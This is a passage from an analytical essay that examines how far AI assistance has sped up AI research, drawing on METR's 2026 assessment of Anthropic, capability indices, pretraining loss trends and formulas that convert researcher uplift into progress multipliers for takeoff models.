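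Anthropic could also replace line counts with estimates of the hours the work would take by hand, as Epoch AI did for Codex. Epoch told its AI judges that a 500-line renaming job could be quick, while a 60-line change to subtle logic could take a day. Such estimates should handle routine code better than line counts, although METR found that the two were moderately correlated in its transcripts. Estimates made Epoch's way would not fully correct for wordy code, because Epoch asked how long it would take to produce the exact change merged, including any unnecessary parts.

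Estimating the coding share requires records of how researchers spent their time before 2025 and how they spend it now. METR's survey of technical workers asked how they divided their time between activities and how much they used AI for each, and Anthropic could ask its researchers the same questions. Calendars and old project records would help with the earlier period, which people may not remember well.

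Outsiders can check little of this for now. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October 2026 assessment. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were still very unsure how to combine it.

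## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up

Trials, surveys and code counts estimate how much more people produce with AI, and an analyst then has to model how far that extra output speeds up AI progress. The analyst can instead look at progress itself, using a record of model capabilities. If AI has made research much faster, capabilities should be improving faster than they used to.

To measure how much AI has sped up progress, an analyst chooses a measure of capability, fits a trend to an earlier period when AI helped little, divides the recent slope by the earlier one, and decides how much of the change AI caused. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gain 18, progress is 1.8 times as fast. Suppose the company also hired many researchers, which alone would have raised the pace to 12 points a year. The progress multiplier is then 18/12, or 1.5.

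### How a capability index works

A single benchmark is a poor measure of AI progress over several years, because old models score close to zero on hard tests, new models score close to 100% on easy ones, and few tests suit both. A capability index addresses this by using the scores of models tested on more than one benchmark to put many benchmarks on a common scale.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how to build such an index for mathematics. It assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

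P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A program searches for the values that best match all the recorded answers. With a at 1 and b at 0, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 have a 50%, 73% and 88% chance of answering correctly. On a harder question, with b at 3, the same models have a 5%, 12% and 27% chance. Two models that never took the same test can still get scores on the same scale, as long as other models took both tests.

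The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same two fixed points. On Epoch AI's list of ECI scores, Claude 3 Opus has 126.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 21 months later, has 149.9, a gain of between 13 and 14 points a year.

Individual scores are uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 146.6 to 152.6, a width equal to more than five months of progress at that rate. The interval for Claude 3 Opus is about twice as wide. A slope fitted to a few models over one year can therefore be far off even if the method is sound.

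### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR used this approach inside Anthropic for an assessment it published on November 5, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not test the unreleased models themselves.

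The internal scores were valuable because Anthropic uses some models that it never releases. Brinsa explains that METR dated these models by when most employees gained access to them. An outsider who has only public release dates would miss these models and could underestimate the latest progress.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

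This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth and make 1.9 an overestimate. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so their scores would be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

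METR judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a gradable result. It would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x. Most but not all of the team agreed with this judgement.

The judgement relied on more than AECI, and outsiders cannot check the rest. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions, meant to avoid helping competitors, made the work harder to check.

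Readers therefore have to decide how far they trust METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press) reports that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

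The result was higher than some close observers had expected. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### A steeper trend or a single jump

A company's scores can rise quickly over a year because progress has sped up or because one model was much better than the last. An improvement from a single model might happen only once, so a takeoff model should not be based on the assumption that progress will continue at that rate.

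A straight line fitted to one year of data can confuse the two. Suppose scores rise at a steady 15 points a year, except for a jump of six points halfway through the year. If the data points are evenly spaced, the fitted slope is

15 + (1.5 × 6) = 24 points a year,

which is 1.6 times the underlying rate. Scores from the following months would reveal the mistake, because they would again rise at 15 points a year.

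Claude Mythos Preview may have been such a jump. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped with Mythos and otherwise rose at their old rate. That is hard to argue once the unreleased models are included, because they continue the steeper trend. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

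Progress could have both jumped and sped up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart under several assumptions. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted quite well. The ratio was 1.69 when the slope changed ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow for the time researchers need to make use of a new model. On these fits, the jump explains part of the apparent acceleration, but much of it remains.

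The measured pace also depends on which models are included. The line dprkay drew through Anthropic's models without the Mythos ones rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. At those rates the lines would soon cross, so the rates cannot both last. The smaller models may be improving faster because Anthropic used the larger Mythos models to train them, which helps them catch up without improving the best model. Estimates of the pace at the frontier should give such gains little weight.

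dprkay's own guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. With error bars this large, dprkay adds, the true scores might instead follow a smooth curve or even a single straight line.

### How much of the increase AI caused

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before, the excess over the old pace is 0.9, and AI's part of it is

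0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

AI on its own would thus have raised the old pace to about 1.7 times, not 1.9.

The progress multiplier instead compares the present pace with what it would be today without AI. The remaining 20% of the excess, or 0.18, comes from other causes, so the pace without AI would be 1.18. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives about 1.6. The next table repeats this calculation for other values.

| Present pace relative to the old pace | Multiplier if AI caused 50% of the excess | Multiplier if AI caused 80% | Multiplier if AI caused all of it |
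|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

Two assumptions in the table probably make the multiplier too low. The first is that AI did not speed up progress from March 2024 to October 2025, though programmers already had useful AI assistants. If AI had made progress 5% faster in that period, the multiplier in the middle row would be about 1.7 instead of 1.6. The second is that progress would have kept its old pace without AI or any other new cause. If it would have slowed to 0.8 of that pace because easy discoveries were running out, the other causes would bring it back only to 0.98, and the multiplier would be about 1.9.

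The 80% figure is the weakest number in the calculation. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and another favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, indicating only that it was not AI. METR calls its own estimate subjective and substantially uncertain.

The figure also describes October 2026, whereas the 1.9 is an average over the preceding year. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the first few months. If AI caused half of the excess on average over the year and 80% by the end, the multiplier was 1.3 for the whole year, even if it was 1.6 or higher in October.

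METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, which outsiders could not easily have established. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. He also writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. An analyst who used the public estimates would attribute too much of Anthropic's progress to compute and too little to research.

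More chips for experiments can lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A larger supply of experiment compute could therefore speed up progress without any help from AI, even if growth in training compute has not sped up.

Measuring algorithmic progress directly would help, but the available estimates are too rough to detect a change of this size. Most evidence suggests that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, and perhaps tenfold or more. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

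### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company takes as its models improve, treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a threshold. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities advancing twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from growth in compute or other inputs.

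In April 2026, Anthropic did not appear to think AI was close to doubling the pace of progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes it as saying that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". This fits Anthropic's estimate at the time that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity uplift it had observed.

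Anthropic's August risk report described a much larger effect. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the public version said that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was a speedup of just below 2x, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x.

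METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters only because the policy has a threshold at exactly 2. The measurement is far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03.

In late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speedup of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In about seven months, the company went from crediting people with its progress to warning that AI might soon double it. Some of that change reflects better evidence and some reflects better models, but the public statements don't show how much each contributed.

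Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast and that AI was probably the main reason, which seems to satisfy both conditions. The policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, so a credible forecast of a doubling would be enough.

The case is less certain than it sounds because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared the present with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a period before late 2025. If its fastest earlier pace was 20% higher than METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure would be a 1.67-fold increase under the policy's definition. The second condition is also ambiguous, because AI could be the main cause of a doubling without being able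 to double the pace alone, as the 80% estimate suggests.

Whether Anthropic's multiplier is 1.9 or 2.1 makes little difference to a takeoff model. Such a model requires the multiplier and its uncertainty, and the policy's yes-or-no answer leaves out most of that information.

### New training methods as a rival cause

AI progress has accelerated before, and AI assistance was not the reason. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when coding agents were still of little use. Around that time, companies started to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to train them with much more reinforcement learning.

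Epoch AI studied the change more closely in April 2026, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its own mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight types of curve to each measure, including a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and curves that rise ever faster. It compared the curves by fitting each one to the earlier data, checking its predictions for the following months, then adding one more observation and repeating. This penalises complicated curves that fit past scores closely but predict new ones badly.

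Progress had sped up on the first three measures. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. The line for reasoning models began with a one-time jump, then rose two to three times as steeply as the line for other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suspects that Anthropic's recent acceleration is the same event arriving late. The 2024 change in the overall trend came from OpenAI, whose models began to improve about twice as fast. Anthropic's did not. Its own trend steepened in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and this shows up in the ordinary ECI without any internal data. Each company has therefore doubled its pace once. If large-scale training in reasoning explains OpenAI's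 doubling, it might explain Anthropic's too, with no need for coding agents.

METR's evidence against a one-time jump does not rebut this argument. OpenAI's models kept improving at the new rate after 2024, so a new training method might produce a lasting change in slope. METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist about timing, since it gives causes other than AI a large role in late 2025. They disagree about why the pace was still high a year later, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redacted evidence.

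OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily, so if agents have a large effect, its models' progress should have sped up a second time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index has a break in trend in early 2026. This is some evidence against a large and immediate effect from agents, but it is not decisive, because better algorithms may take months to reach a finished model, and agents might have prevented a slowdown at OpenAI.

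Future scores should help separate the explanations. If a single change in training method caused the speed-up, Anthropic's scores would probably keep rising at the new rate, or rise more slowly once the company could no longer shift more compute to reinforcement learning. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already takes so large a share of compute that it may be impossible to double that share again. If AI assistance is the main cause and keeps improving, scores should rise even faster.

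### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmark scores depend on every stage of training, while pretraining loss covers only the first, in which a model learns to predict text. To measure it, researchers give the model text it was not trained on and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model does as well as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

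In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026) published this measure for OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use it for shared safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and at an annual rate of about 17% after it.

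The ratio is large partly because the earlier slope was small. If the loss had earlier fallen by 0.044 a year instead of 0.022, the same recent progress would have given a ratio of about 3.5. Techkoll reports that METR's estimate ranges from about four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend.

Ordinary delays might account for much of the change. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then trained on more of the chips it already had.

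As a rough calculation, suppose the two slow years and the nine months after February 2026 were one delayed period. The loss fell by about 0.044 over the two slow years and 0.117 over the next nine months, an average of 0.059 a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier rate instead of 7.1. Part of the remaining increase would come from chips and staff.

Anthropic's figures fit this explanation reasonably well. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on December 4, and METR's updated analysis found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason for the difference, according to Techkoll, is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different text, so their losses are not directly comparable.

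AI may have contributed, since OpenAI's researchers credited Codex with a part in the insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI to help produce a burst of discoveries in training algorithms as early as 2027. That suggests he does not think the main effect has happened yet.

Even if AI had caused the whole change, 7.1 would not be a progress multiplier for capabilities, because capabilities can improve with little change in pretraining loss. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Kaplan likewise reports that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss.

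At OpenAI in 2026, by contrast, the loss improved sharply while the capability indices kept to their trend. In a note on December 5, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this. Besides differing in loss, models differ in how well they use longer answers, and both the ECI and METR's index let them write at length. A company can therefore improve its scores by getting more out of each extra token, even if its base models barely improve. If OpenAI made faster progress on prediction in 2026 but slower progress on using long answers, the two could cancel out in an index.

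### Choosing a scale

A ratio of slopes measures acceleration only if a point represents the same amount of improvement at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Capability, unlike length, has no natural unit that would guarantee this. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 115 and 144. Progress looks 1.9 times as fast in the second year. If each point above 115 represents only half as much real improvement, the models still rank in the same order, but the second year's gain is worth 14.5 of the earlier points and progress did not speed up.

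The formula behind an index limits the choice of scale but does not determine it, since other assumptions about task difficulty can fit the same results. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much this matters in practice. The problem remains even when a measure has a familiar unit. Time horizons are naturally measured in hours, but analysts usually plot their logarithm, and steady growth on that plot is exponential growth in hours.

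If the ECI exaggerated progress near 150 points, every company's progress should appear to speed up as its models reached that level. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, but nostalgebraist sees no second break in OpenAI's trend. Opus 4.5 scored almost the same three months later, at about the time Anthropic's trend steepened. A distorted scale alone would not easily explain this difference between the companies, although the scores are noisy.

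For a takeoff model, using one scale consistently also matters more than finding the true one. A modeler who measures the current pace in ECI points can estimate the distance from today's models to full automation in ECI points too.

### Tuning to benchmarks

Companies know which tests the public watches and can train their models to do well on similar tasks, so scores may rise faster than the models' usefulness. Benchmark designers also write new tests in response to the latest models, which dprkay thinks could bias an index towards straight-line trends.

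Epoch found acceleration on three of its four measures, but not on WeirdML V2. On that benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and cannot use outside tools. Companies have not focused on these conditions in recent training. The other three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may have sped up only on that kind of task. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

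METR's assessment has the same limitation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that most of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and the link to messier work is uncertain. This matters for takeoff because research includes choosing problems and judging unclear results. Even if progress on benchmarks has become twice as fast, progress in the abilities that would speed up research next might have accelerated less.

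Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal gives mixed evidence on whether AI progress has sped up. The best models' savings in computing time grew faster from December 2025, but the quality of their final results did not improve any faster.

An index can also understate progress if its benchmarks are saturated, as Anthropic's increasingly are, or if the models it measures are specialised. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, discusses an internal model that Anthropic described as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 but that scored only 1.5 AECI points higher, or about a month of progress. The commentary suggests that the score was too low because Anthropic built the model for internal use and did not train it in a broad range of skills. If companies increasingly build models to help with their own research, a general index could miss some of the progress most relevant to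 takeoff.

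## Converting the estimates and setting a model's inputs

Two estimates of AI's effect on research can look inconsistent just because they measure different things. For example, a researcher uplift of 3 and a progress multiplier of 1.6 could both be right about the same company in the same month. Converting every estimate to the same quantity shows which ones actually disagree. Modelers need the same conversions to turn the evidence into the input their model takes.

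### From uplift to pace

The quickest conversion uses the exponents that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research chose, 0.55 for researcher uplift and 0.45 for experiment compute. If experiment compute is unchanged, the uplift of 2.83 that Kwa calculated from Anthropic's code output gives a research pace of

2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77

times the old one. Working backwards, a doubled research pace requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5. Kwa thinks AI would basically have to automate more than 90% of coding to get there, and in July 2026 thought this could happen within the next year or so.

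Kwa estimates that experiment compute also grows threefold a year, which by itself multiplies the pace of research by about 1.6 (3^0.45). If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift rose to 3.5, research would go about 5.1 times as fast (8^0.45 × 2), before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. If the company would have bought the chips anyway, only the factor of 2 from uplift belongs in a progress multiplier.

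### From a doubled pace back to uplift

Cotra starts at the other end, with METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before. Because larger training runs supply part of that growth, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times. Those are the figures one gets if algorithms normally supply two thirds or half of capability growth:

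(2 − 1/3)/(2/3) = 2.5 and (2 − 1/2)/(1/2) = 3.

Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain. The next step is to treat labor and experiment compute as about equally important, which means giving each an exponent of 0.5. The speedup in labor then has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly guesses that the uplift needed to hold that pace reaches about 10 after several months of faster progress.

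The guess is sensitive to how long the faster pace has lasted. Suppose research inputs used to triple every year, which was just enough to keep progress steady. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, inputs have to grow by a factor of 3^2.5 ≈ 15.6 a year. Staff and chips still supply a factor of 3, so AI has to supply the remaining factor of 5.2. With an exponent of 0.5 on labor, uplift has to grow by a factor of 5.2² ≈ 27 a year, or by about a third every month. Starting from 6.25, the square of 2.5, it would pass 10 within two months.

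### Why the answers differ

Kwa's conversion requires an uplift of 3.5 and Cotra's requires about 10, mostly because Kwa doubles the pace of research, while Cotra doubles the growth of capabilities, which depends only partly on research. Cotra also uses a slightly lower exponent on labor and adds the allowance for ideas getting harder to find. The table gives the uplift needed before that allowance, for both exponents and for the ends of the range Redwood considers plausible.

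| Speed of algorithmic progress | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old rate | 10 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 times | 21 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 3 times | 39 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 4.8 |

The exponent matters more than anything else in the table. If algorithms supply half of capability growth, an exponent of 0.3 is enough to produce Anthropic's April estimate that a doubling would take an uplift of about 40, which looked extreme beside Redwood's 5.3.

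Analysts also have to check whether an uplift is serial or parallel. A serial uplift of 10 makes each researcher ten times as fast, while a parallel uplift of 10 is equivalent to having ten times as many researchers. In the AI Futures Model, the successor to the model behind AI 2027, the serial uplift is the square root of the parallel uplift, so ten times as many researchers is equivalent to about a threefold speedup. By that rule, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on serial uplift is the same as 0.275 on parallel uplift. Putting a parallel uplift of 10 into Greenblatt's formula without converting it would give a research pace of 3.5 instead of 1.9.

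### Can labor replace experiment compute?

Formulas with fixed exponents assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and experiment compute, which means faster researchers can always partly make up for a shortage of compute. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits how fast research can go, however fast the researchers become. The next table shows the effect of an uplift of 10 with compute unchanged and Greenblatt's exponents as the weights.

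| Elasticity | Research pace with an uplift of 10 | Research pace with unlimited uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.87 | 3.2 | about 200 |
| 1 | 3.5 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 5.1 | no limit |

The best-known attempt to measure this elasticity is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They reasoned that a company will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and that the size of the increase shows how easily compute can substitute for labor. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute per employee rose steeply as chips became cheaper, which gave an elasticity of 2.58.

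The answer reversed when Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and as those models grow, a given number of chips can run fewer such tests. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

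Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI estimates that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went on final training runs, which would make experiment compute nine times training compute instead of a third of it. The elasticity would be the same if the assumed ratio were wrong by a constant factor, but not if the true ratio changed over the decade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a review that Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, still calls the findings inconclusive.

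Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers imagined having abundant AI labor and estimated how quickly they could make ten years' worth of ordinary progress. Most said the main constraint would be how long experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

Company budgets, however, suggest that labor and compute are not strong complements. If they were, companies would spend a shrinking share of their money on compute as it got cheaper, but in Whitfill and Wu's data the share going to wages fell. According to Mowshowitz, METR's October assessment also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis.

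The measured pace is some evidence about how easily labor can replace compute. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, research could never go more than 2.2 times as fast on the same chips. So if Anthropic's algorithms really are improving 2.5 times as fast, either the elasticity is higher than 0.5 or the company has added more experiment compute than its old trend would have supplied.

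*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. Using Greenblatt's exponents, Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. For example, if algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast and compute stays on trend, uplift must be 5.3. If the company also raises experiment compute to 2.5 times its trend, an uplift of 2.5 is enough. The faster researchers alone would then have raised the pace to 2.5^0.55 ≈ 1.66 times the original, which is 44% of the total increase (0.66 of 1.5).

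How strong this argument is depends on how much compute Anthropic added. Even if Tadepalli is right, someone could reply that AI caused the extra compute too, since the company bought it to keep up with faster researchers. A takeoff model that tracks compute separately should still leave the extra compute out of the multiplier to avoid counting it twice.

Agents also use chips that could have run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents took a fifth of the compute that used to run experiments, research would slow by about 10% (0.8^0.45 ≈ 0.90), and researchers would need an uplift of about 1.2 to offset the loss.

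A company could measure the elasticity by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive. Running the experiment with AI labor instead of human labor would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### From uplift to a fraction

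The fixed-list formula can be rearranged to give the automated fraction that fits a known uplift:

f = (1 − 1/U)/(1 − 1/s).

An answer requires s, the speed at which AI does its share of the work.

| Speed of AI on its share | Fraction that gives an uplift of 4 | Uplift from a fraction of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times faster | 94% | 2.8 |
| 10 times faster | 83% | 3.6 |
| Instant | 75% | 5.0 |

An AI that works four times as fast as people would have to do all of the work to give an uplift of 4, and a slower AI could not reach that uplift. The average uplift of 12x in Anthropic's Slack polls would require AI to do at least 92% of a fixed list of tasks, even if it worked instantly. Claude did none of Anthropic's research with full autonomy in August, so much of that 12x probably comes from new tasks or from overestimates.

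Knowing what fraction of research work AI does still leaves the progress multiplier very uncertain, as Anthropic's index of its own research work shows. If Claude instantly did the 26% of the work that it led in August and gave no other help, researcher uplift would be 1.35. With Greenblatt's exponents and Redwood's assumption that algorithms account for two thirds of capability growth, the progress multiplier would be 1.1. If Claude instantly did the 90% on which it at least collaborated, uplift would be 10 and the multiplier would be 2.7.

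A multiplier is also consistent with a wide range of automated fractions. If AI alone made Anthropic's capabilities grow 1.6 times as fast, the same assumptions give an uplift of about 3.2. The automated fraction would then be 69% if AI does its share instantly, or 86% if it does its share five times as fast as people. The fraction could also be much smaller if AI helps people choose better experiments, which the fixed-list formula does not count.

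After conversion, the estimates for Anthropic still disagree. The table uses Greenblatt's exponents throughout and leaves out harder ideas and extra compute.

| Evidence | Date | Researcher uplift | Growth of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task index, if AI saves 22% to 40% of hours | August 2026 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| Code output | April to June 2026 | 2.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
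| Poll of research staff | March 2026 | 4 | 1.8 times |
| Slack polls | October 2026 | 12 | 2.9 times |
| Capability index, worked backwards | October 2026 | 3.2 | 1.6 times |

Differences in date explain little of this disagreement, since the August index gives a lower figure than the March poll. The savings assumed for the task index may be too small, or the index may omit AI's effect on decisions. The polls probably count work of little value. Some gains attributed to AI in the capability index may have come from experiment compute or new training methods. Agreement between two rows is also weaker evidence than it seems if both depend on the same exponent. Lowering that exponent to 0.3 would cut the estimate based on code output to about 1.2 but leave the measured 1.6 unchanged.

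### How published models set their inputs

Davidson's 2023 model predates useful coding agents, so it could not be based on usage records or trials of them. Its central input, the 10,000-fold increase in effective compute on the way to full automation, was a best guess. Later models are based on more data, but most of the values that matter here are still judgement calls.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses both inputs that this kind of evidence can inform. It estimates effective compute from METR's time horizons and assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. A production function then converts that share into coding labor. The time horizons are measured, but the modelers position the curve to match their own estimate of the current uplift from coding tools. The median of that estimate is a parallel uplift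 of 1.8 at the start of 2026, equivalent to a serial uplift of about 1.3.

Other choices also require judgement. The elasticity between research tasks is about one third. The median elasticity between labor and compute is about 0.87, and 1 is within the plausible range. Another parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that this parameter alone could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

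METR built its small model partly to avoid that sensitivity. The model takes the fraction of tasks automated, f, as a direct input, set between 25% and 50% for January 2026. By the formula 1/(1 − f), that range gives an uplift of 1.33 to 2. METR calls this range and the other parameters "educated guesses", based on other models and on asking around. METR assumes that computing power will grow 2.6-fold a year in the near term, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates. It thinks testing the model against the past is probably not feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

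The exponent on labor in METR's model is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so an uplift of 2 speeds up research by only 7% to 27%. This exponent applies to parallel labor. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 converts to 0.275 for parallel labor, which is within METR's range, so the two estimates are closer than the unconverted numbers suggest.

METR's forecast depends only modestly on the starting fraction. The date of 99% automation depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much better AI must become to automate more of the work. METR guesses that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute. Several comparable estimates made over time would narrow the forecast more than one careful estimate of today's fraction, because they would show how fast the fraction rises as models improve.

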